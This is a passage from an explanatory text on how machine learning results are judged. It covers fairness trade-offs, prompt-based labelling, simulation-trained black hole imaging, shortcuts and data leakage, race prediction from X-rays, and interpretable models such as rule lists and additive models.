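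Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those rated high are later re-arrested, as are 20% of those rated low. If 500 people in the first group are re-arrested, 750 must have been rated high, including 300 who are never re-arrested. If 300 people in the second group are re-arrested, 250 must have been rated high, including 100 who are never re-arrested. A high rating means the same in both groups, but among people who are not re-arrested, 60% of the first group (300 of 500) get a high rating, compared with 14% of the second (100 of 700). Mathematicians have proved that no score can satisfy both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal rates of re-arrest.

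### When a prompt defines the target

To sort 10,000 messages from residents by topic, a city used to need staff to label some of them by hand and then train a model on the labels. Now it can instead prompt a language model to identify the topic of each message, but it still has to make the same decisions. The prompt defines the target, a list of allowed labels limits the possible answers, and a rule converts the model's text into one of those labels.

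A small change in the prompt can change what a model extracts. A model prompted to find complaints may not flag a message to the city such as "Please tell me when you will collect the rubbish you missed last week", but it probably will if prompted to find messages from dissatisfied writers. Someone has to decide what the city wants to count before either result can be called an error.

The list of allowed labels can change the result even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose that for one message the model gives a probability of 0.25 to "noise", 0.20 to "rubbish" and 0.55 to "other". Software that accepts all three labels records "other". Software that accepts only the first two rescales their probabilities to about 0.56 and 0.44 and records "noise". If many messages are like this one, the city will wrongly conclude that its residents mostly complain about noise, because the list had no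 label for other subjects.

If the model may answer in its own words, it might write that a message is mostly about rubbish but also mentions noise. A rule that takes the first label in the text records "rubbish", while a rule that looks for the word "noise" before anything else records "noise". Developers can also put a few sorted messages into the prompt as examples. These do not alter the parameters, but they guide the output much as training examples would, and if all the sample complaints are angry, the model may overlook polite ones. Staff can check the results against messages they have sorted themselves, provided that they and the prompt use the same definition. (A later section covers the errors that come from choosing among prompts.)

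### Learning from simulated black holes

Scientists sometimes have no recorded answers and simulate training examples instead, which builds their theories into the data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines this problem for the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes whose resolution approaches that of a single dish as wide as the Earth. The network takes only sparse and noisy samples of the incoming radio waves, so many very different images fit its data.

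Training data matter when more than one answer fits a measurement. In a toy case, a telescope measures only the total brightness of two spots, which is 10, so brightnesses of 8 and 2 fit the measurement perfectly, as do 5 and 5. A method trained on simulations in which the first spot is always four times as bright as the second will return 8 and 2, while one trained on simulations with equal spots will return 5 and 5.

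The Event Horizon Telescope's researchers made the first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, published in 2019, using general assumptions, such as smoothness, and compared the results of several methods. They trusted the ring because it appeared across methods and settings, but not the positions of the bright spots on it, which varied. A later machine-learning method called PRIMO extracts common patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes surrounded by hot gas, then finds the combination of patterns that best fits the telescope's data. In the simulations, particular fine details accompany particular coarse shapes, so PRIMO can add details finer than the telescope can resolve. Its image of M87's black hole is about twice as sharp as the 2019 image.

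PRIMO's developers have tested how much the result depends on the simulations. When they trained PRIMO on simulated black holes with one spin rate, it could still reconstruct simulated images of black holes with other rates. Patterns taken from random blobs also worked, though PRIMO needed more of them. But the simulations assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations. Any agreement between the old and new images is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be.

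The simulations are a greater worry for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None that the telescope's researchers tried matched all eleven observed properties they checked, and they cannot tell which assumption is wrong. If the real black hole differs from every simulation in the training set, PRIMO's image of it may be biased.

Doboszewski and Elder set out conditions for trusting such methods. The training examples should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should track the biases their choices may introduce. Researchers should also test a method in a domain already explored by other means, and in a new domain accept its results only where independent methods agree. The extra detail in PRIMO's images fails this last condition because no independent method can check it, so Doboszewski and Elder conclude that it is not reliable. Their concern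 is with the simulations rather than the opacity of machine learning, since PRIMO uses no deep neural network and is fairly transparent as an algorithm.

Scientists accept opaque methods when people can check the results. In one project, volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. A network trained on their labels proposed 2,487 more, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them without needing to know how the network worked.

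Testing a model on held-back examples from the simulations it was trained on is not an adequate check, because those examples share the training data's assumptions. In a cosmology project that Doboszewski and Elder describe, a network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Test data from the first set would not have revealed this failure.

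### Should predictions decide what happens to people?

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan oppose predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Admitting students by their predicted grades is an example, but admitting them by a fixed test score or by imitating past admissions decisions is not. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, listed 47 applications and examined eight closely. Two of their seven objections are that proxies do not match goals and that training data do not match the place where the system is used.

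The most fundamental objection is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of going to hospital with or without extra care, while another's chance would fall from 40% to 10% with it. If a hospital has one place for extra care and gives it to the patient at highest risk, it will choose the first patient, who won't benefit, even if its predictions are perfect. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A decision based on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely.

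They also doubt that anyone can predict people's lives very accurately. The company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. In a 2021 study, the tool's AUC was 0.63. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it by then.

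The other objections concern how people respond to the system and how it treats them. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by expected years of life after a transplant would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed earlier would have been more likely to receive a transplant. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly identified 30,000 parents as welfare fraudsters, often because of incorrect data, and they had no effective way to contest the finding. Developers can add an appeals process, but handling appeals takes staff time that the system was supposed to save. Equalising a system's performance across groups may also leave long-standing inequalities in place.

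Defenders have replied that some decisions need only a prediction. According to Wang and colleagues, Kleinberg and co-authors give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella has no effect on the rain, and believe that many policy problems are similar. Wang and colleagues say they found no such problem among the applications they studied. They argue that even Kleinberg's main example, deciding who should have a hip or knee replaced, requires knowing what the operation would change.

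Another defence of prediction is that its alternatives are flawed. Johnson and Zhang argue that bureaucratic rules have vague goals, that officials seldom test them, and that they divide people into crude categories, such as above or below the poverty line. Human judgement is inconsistent and often biased. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but reply that governments could test their rules, and that simple formulas people can calculate by hand often predict about as well as machine learning.

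In the health-care study, Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases from a badly chosen target are fixable. The 84% reduction supports that conclusion against the claim that design changes cannot easily repair such systems. But the new target did not show which patients the programme would help. The doctors had only a small effect on enrolment, which is a reason not to assume that human judgement will do better.

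Wang and colleagues would require developers to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they wrote that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms". The second claim is easier to test, because one can check whether a system delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise. Whether to withdraw a system that falls short also depends on how well the rule or official replacing it would perform on the same cases.

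## Shortcuts, leaked answers and signals people cannot see

A high test score shows that a model's inputs contain something that predicts the answer, but not what that something is. The model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the collected data but not where people will use the model. The data may contain leakage, information about the answer that nobody would have in real use. Or the model may have found a real signal that people cannot see. The score can be equally high in all three cases, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

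### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC (the chance that it scores a patient with pneumonia above one without) of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

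Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignores the patient's lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule ranks the one with pneumonia higher 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In 25% of pairs both images come from the same hospital, so the rule cannot separate them, and in the remaining 2% it is wrong. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

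A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A network trained to do so recognised the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The researchers also built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from Indiana. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its AUC rose on new patients from the training hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

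This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885. People also labelled the Indiana images, while software labelled the others. The shortcut relies on a real difference between the two hospitals, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients have pneumonia, because they are all at the same hospital.

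Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a simpler shortcut in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag in the corner naming their source, and an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, had learned to rely on it. The researchers noticed this with an attribution map, which scores how much each pixel contributes to an answer, and confirmed it by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The ordinary test had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags.

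A neural network trained on the same photographs did not use the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders of the pictures. Software had added these borders to make the pictures square, and in pictures of aeroplanes they were mostly plain blue.

### Answering questions about missing pictures

Recent models that accept both text and images can also get high scores for the wrong reason. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of questions about images and videos, then removed the visual material without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy, and they often described pictures that did not exist. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because guessing also earns points. A model that normally gets 80% of four-option questions right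 would keep about 31% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

The same researchers took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same set, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model was released a year before the questions appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. It must therefore have inferred many of the answers from the wording and structure of the questions. However much models improve, these questions will not be a good test of whether a model can read an X-ray.

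Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, looked for the source of such clues. They chose 175 medical-journal questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the picture and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. The researchers then replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% with the picture, because the questions were now easier, but fell to 20% without it, so it had apparently been using familiar combinations of options.

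A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. When Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. If it had ignored the pictures, it would have kept giving its old answers and done far worse. It seems to have relied on the picture in many cases and on learned associations in others, though some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

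### How answers leak into the data

A model can also do well on test questions because they were in its training data, which is one form of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers measure accuracy on the training examples |
| Preparing training and test data together | Software uses test records to fill gaps in training records |
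| Choosing inputs with the test data | Researchers keep the inputs that best predict the answers in all the records |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Training on the future | A model learns from 2018 records and the researchers test it on 2015 |
| Related examples | Training and test data contain different tissue images from the same patient |
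| Unrepresentative test data | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

Choosing inputs with the test data can make worthless measurements look perfect. Suppose researchers have ten patients and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that are no better than coin flips. Each measurement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses, so on average about one will. If the researchers pick that measurement first and then set aside five patients for testing, it will score 100% on the test. If they set aside the five patients first, about 31 measurements will match the diagnoses of the other five. Whichever one they pick will, on average, be right for half of the test patients.

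Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include some shortcuts. They list the pneumonia study under unrepresentative test data, because X-rays from one hospital do not represent those from another. The distinction still matters when fixing a model, because removing a leak may only require splitting the data again, while removing a shortcut may require data from other places.

Their article counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. Almost a quarter of these come from a single review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total is a poor guide to how common leakage is in science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not take a random sample of papers. They regard it as a minimum, since most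 of the reviews they collected did not check the papers' code. Leakage can go unnoticed even in prominent work. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked whether results hold once the leaks are removed. They chose research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in that field claimed that complex models, such as large collections of decision trees, were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Their search found 124 papers, and they kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data.

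Four of the 12 papers had errors, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One paper filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others wrongly reused a data set with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for civil war itself.

Filling in missing values can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Suppose many records lack a figure for average income, and software replaces each missing figure with the average for records with the same outcome. It might enter $612 for the records where a war broke out and $948 for those where there was peace. A decision tree can then learn that exactly $612 means war, and this will work on the test data too if the software filled in the training and test data together. Logistic regression cannot single out one value like this, because its estimate can only rise or fall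 steadily as income rises. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones fitted the false patterns more easily.

With the errors corrected, complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. This result for civil wars does not show that complex models are useless elsewhere. Readers could not have found the errors from the text of the papers, which is a strong argument for publishing code and data. Small test sets were another problem. One of the 12 papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.95.

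### Recognising recorded race in medical images

Sometimes a model finds a pattern that experts cannot see and that also works in new places. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than a biological category. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The study's three main collections held chest X-rays from 53,073, 65,400 and 90,518 patients. The networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 when tested on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on patients from a different one. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms.

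The researchers tested several possible sources of this signal.

| Possible source | What the model used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 or less |
| Breast tissue | Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Recorded diagnoses alone | 0.61 or less |
| Several of these combined | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 or less |
| Bone density | Chest X-rays without their brightest parts | 0.94–0.96 |

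None of these explains AUCs above 0.95. The networks also worked when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, which counts against a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole. Networks could even recognise race after a filter had removed so much of the image that radiologists were no longer sure it was an X-ray.

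The tests do not fully rule out ordinary explanations. An X-ray contains much more detail about a person's build than body-mass index, which is a single number. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC fell to 0.75. This might mean that disease contributes to the signal, or that balancing the data left too few images for training. However, the AUC was still 0.94 among patients with no recorded disease.

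*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, reached a different conclusion. Its networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race indirectly, through known differences between the groups in their data. The source of the signal may therefore vary with the type of data. The result does not refute the X-ray findings, because the two kinds of image show different things. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the signal need not come from an image. None of these studies identifies the source in chest X-rays.

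Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from medical images. The results show that a hospital cannot keep information about race from a model by leaving race out of the inputs, and that blurring or cropping the images is unlikely to work either. Gichoya and colleagues also suggest that medical models appear to use race in ways that lead to different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments do not establish this. A network trained to find pneumonia may or may not use the same information as one trained to predict race. Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models are less accurate for some groups, but such a gap can have other causes.

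### Judging character from faces

Some researchers have claimed that models can read character or criminality from a face. In a 2016 preprint, *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they labelled as criminals. They reported nearly 90% accuracy, while always answering "not a criminal" would have been right 61% of the time.

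The photographs of the criminals came from the police, while those of the non-criminals came from the internet. A classifier could therefore have learned differences in lighting, cameras or image processing, much as the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals. In the 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed to differences in expression and clothing, such as the white collars on the non-criminals in the published examples. Cropping out the collars would not remove the differences in expression or image quality.

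Even with identical cameras, a high score could have several explanations. A face shows a person's age and may show signs of poverty or ethnicity, so a classifier could learn which groups the police arrest most often. Judges and juries may also be harsher on people whose faces look untrustworthy to them. The face would then predict convictions without predicting behaviour. The claim could still be true if something such as hormones affected both the face and behaviour, but the accuracy Wu and Zhang reported is no evidence of that, because the other explanations predict the same result.

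Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the classifier on police identity photographs of men without criminal records. If it called these men criminals, it would be recognising the source of the photographs. A better study would photograph everyone with the same camera and the same neutral expression, before anyone knew who would commit a crime. It would compare people of the same age and background, and measure what they did rather than whether a court convicted them. If the classifier still worked, and also worked in another country, the claim would deserve to be taken seriously, but so far the result shows only that the two sets of photographs differ.

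### Checking what a score depends on

External validation, which means testing a model on data from another site, can expose shortcuts that do not exist there, but the result depends on the site chosen. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at the NIH, 0.725 in Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The fall in Indiana was small enough to be due to chance, so a team that tested only there might have concluded that the network worked everywhere. External validation also fails to expose a shortcut that exists at both sites. If the score falls, the cause may be different patients or different labelling rather than a shortcut.

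Another check is to remove the suspected cue, or to add it where it does not belong, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. A model may have used a cue even if its score stays the same after the cue is removed. Gichoya and colleagues could cover any one of nine parts of an X-ray with little effect on race prediction, because the other parts carried the same information.

Looking for correlations is less reliable than changing the image and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a network bases its answers only on the lungs, and an auditor tests it with images from a hospital where most pneumonia patients also have a marker in the corner of the image. The network's answers will correlate with the marker, even though removing it would not change them. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested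 this problem with artificial images. They trained models on a misleading cue and then reversed its correlation with the answer in the images used for the audit. A method based on correlations correctly identified the direction of the cue's effect in 18% of cases, compared with 92% for a method that used the models' activations. The activation method requires access to the model's internals, and it failed for cues that depended on an object's position in the image.

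Splitting the data by person prevents a model from scoring well by recognising people. Suppose 100 patients have ten scans each, and software puts each scan into the test data with a probability of one in five. The chance that all ten of a patient's scans end up there is about 1 in 10 million, so practically every patient in the test data will also be in the training data. Zech and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the images of each Mount Sinai and NIH patient in the same set. For predictions about the future, researchers should train the model on records from before a certain date and test it on later ones.

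No way of splitting the data will expose an input that reveals the answer in every record, such as the drugs in the blood pressure example. Someone who knows how the records were made has to check whether each input would be available when the model makes its prediction.

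## Models simple enough to read

If a model is simple enough to read, someone who knows how the records were made can check directly how it uses them. Researchers call such models interpretable. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised kinds. These models still learn from examples, but developers restrict their form so that a person can follow every step from the inputs to the output.

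### Rules, trees and points

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a reader goes through in order until one applies. Rudin gives an example that a program called CORELS produced from court records in Broward County, Florida.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
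3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests, although COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. A longer form is also more likely to contain a typing error. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

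CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest total of its error rate on the training examples and a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a three-rule list that gets 34% of the examples wrong totals 0.37 and a six-rule list that gets 32% wrong totals 0.38, so the program keeps the shorter list. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but CORELS can rule out large groups of lists without trying them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

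Each path through a decision tree amounts to one if-then rule, so a tree with eight endings is a set of eight rules.

A reader calculates a point score by adding up a few whole numbers. One such score, described by Rudin, estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets one point for each of four facts, including two or more previous arrests and an age of 18 to 24 at release, and loses one point if they are 40 or over.

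| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 45-year-old with no previous arrests scores −1. Doctors have long made scoring systems like this by hand, but an algorithm chose which facts this one uses and how many points each is worth.

### One curve for each input

Each extra point in that table multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) A generalised additive model works in the same way but replaces the points with curves:

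log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability, b is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the input variables, and training determines the shape of each curve f. To use the model, a reader finds the height of each curve at a person's value for that variable, adds these heights to b, and converts the total into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. About a tenth of the patients died, which corresponds to a constant of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other curves add up to zero, an 86-year-old with that fever has a total of about −0.85 and a 30% risk of death. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27, so the total is −1.47 and the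 risk is 19%.

A sum of separate curves cannot represent inputs that change each other's effects, as income and savings did in the four-row loan table. Developers can therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs and display each one as a coloured map. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. In the pair that combines age and cancer, the predicted risk among patients with cancer is highest for the youngest, while among patients without cancer it rises with age.

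### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia model grew out of a mid-1990s project that aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

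The pattern was real because doctors considered asthmatic patients to be in such danger that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

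The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but it could not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care, and a network would then have rated them as low risks too. The team chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

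Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on the records of 9,847 patients from the project and found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The heart-rate curve was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the records gave normal rates as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate in that range.

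An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive. Setting it to zero treats asthmatic patients like average ones, which is still too optimistic if doctors are right that asthma raises the risk. But the expert can't get the correct positive value from the records, which mostly show how asthmatic patients fare with intensive treatment. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining may not help, because a related input such as wheezing can take over part of its effect.

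Test scores would not have exposed the problem, since the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A repaired model may even score worse on the same test. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under ordinary care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

### Rudin's argument

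Rudin argues that models for high-stakes decisions should be readable from the start. The usual alternative is to train a black box and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of it. Rudin says such explanations "must be wrong". A simple model that gave the same output as the black box for every input could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user may not know which.

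A simple model may match every output of a black box and still not show how the black box computes them. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data. A model could then use race to imitate the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

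This argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "having a guarantor is enough for approval, whatever the other answers are", can be exactly true without replacing the model. But such statements can be very hard to find and check for neural networks.

Rudin also argues that requiring readable models sacrifices little accuracy, because a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model. She offers this as a theory, supported by her own experience. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit defaults, the company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead. She reports that readable models did as well as the black boxes, and her team's model won a prize.

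She proposes that nobody use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well readable models perform. The stricter version needs a definition of "equally well". In a second study by Caruana and colleagues, on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a black box had an AUC of 0.7835 and the additive model had 0.7833. That difference would hardly matter to a patient, but a developer could cite it to escape the rule.

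### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Recent results on data in tables only partly support Rudin's theory. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets. One of the models was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one for pneumonia. It rated them with Elo, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. A gap of 400 points means the stronger model should win 91% of the time. In one results table, the explainable boosting machine is rated 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and 1,569 for a neural network called RealMLP. On these figures, the readable model should beat LightGBM on about one data set in five and RealMLP on about one in six.

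The gap has probably grown since then. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes the TabArena leaderboard after it expanded to 59 models. The leader, LimiX-2-1016, was 998 points above the default version of XGBoost, another method based on many trees. With that lead, it should beat default XGBoost more than 99% of the time.

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a loss by 0.0002 counts as much as a large one. They therefore cannot show whether a readable model is accurate enough to belong to the Rashomon set. Erickson and colleagues also did not let analysts improve the input variables, which they acknowledge could change the ranking. Rudin considers the opportunity to make such improvements the main advantage of readable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while understanding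 the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains.

The best readable model depends on the task. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were clearly the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no questions, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and most other methods did about equally well.

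The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a sparrow by adding up how closely its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But the result predates today's large models, and it concerns sorting pictures into fixed categories, which is much easier than answering open questions about a picture or a text.

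### What an imperfect explanation can do

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. In one study they cite, radiologists using a black box to look for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced its answer. They were more likely to follow its correct answers and to overrule its wrong ones. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

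Hatherley and colleagues add that scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false, and that medicine already relies on experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. A doctor can also justify a decision to a patient by combining an explanation with other evidence, such as the system's error rate and the data its developers used.

Hatherley and colleagues also discuss experiments with worse results. Some explanations made people rely on a system too much, and in one case people did worse with explanations than without them. Another study found that methods could produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. Hatherley and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's. They also concede that a justification that differs from the real reason is a poor guide to action. If a bank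 told an applicant that her income was too low when the model had rejected her because of her address, a higher income would not get her the loan.

The radiology result is good evidence that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. But the radiologists were not offered a readable model, so the result does not refute Rudin's case for using one when it is available. Rudin would still permit a black box when no readable model performed as well, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

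### Where readability runs out

A model with a simple form can still be too large to read. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six questions in a row, which allows up to 64 endings, because deeper trees often have hundreds or thousands of branching points and endings. A person can follow one applicant's path through a tree that large, but cannot survey the whole tree to find out which applicants it treats badly.

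The model for hospital readmissions has the same problem. It has 4,456 terms, and studying each for one minute would take 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four terms were total hospital stays and stays in the past twelve, six and three months, which together tripled the odds of readmission. These counts overlap, so the height of one curve doesn't reliably show how much that count matters by itself.

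The inputs may also be opaque. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a model that beat other readable models on nearly all its data sets and came close to XGBoost, but its inputs are features learned by a neural network. A reader can see how much each feature adds to a prediction, but has to rely on a label to know what the feature represents. The bird classifier has a similar weakness, because a deep network determines which parts of two pictures are alike.

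No readable model can do what a large language model does. A table of the word that usually follows each pair of words would be easy to read one row at a time, but it would need 2.5 billion rows for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and two words of context are far too few to answer a question. Rule lists and additive models need a fixed set of meaningful inputs and a single target, as in a bank's loan decisions. A chatbot's developer cannot supply these for a conversation.

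## Explaining predictions from inputs and outputs

When no readable model is adequate, an investigator can still change a black box's inputs and record the output. Most post-hoc explanations come from such experiments, while others use the network's parameters to calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. The result is either a set of attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction, or a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

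### Dividing a score among the inputs

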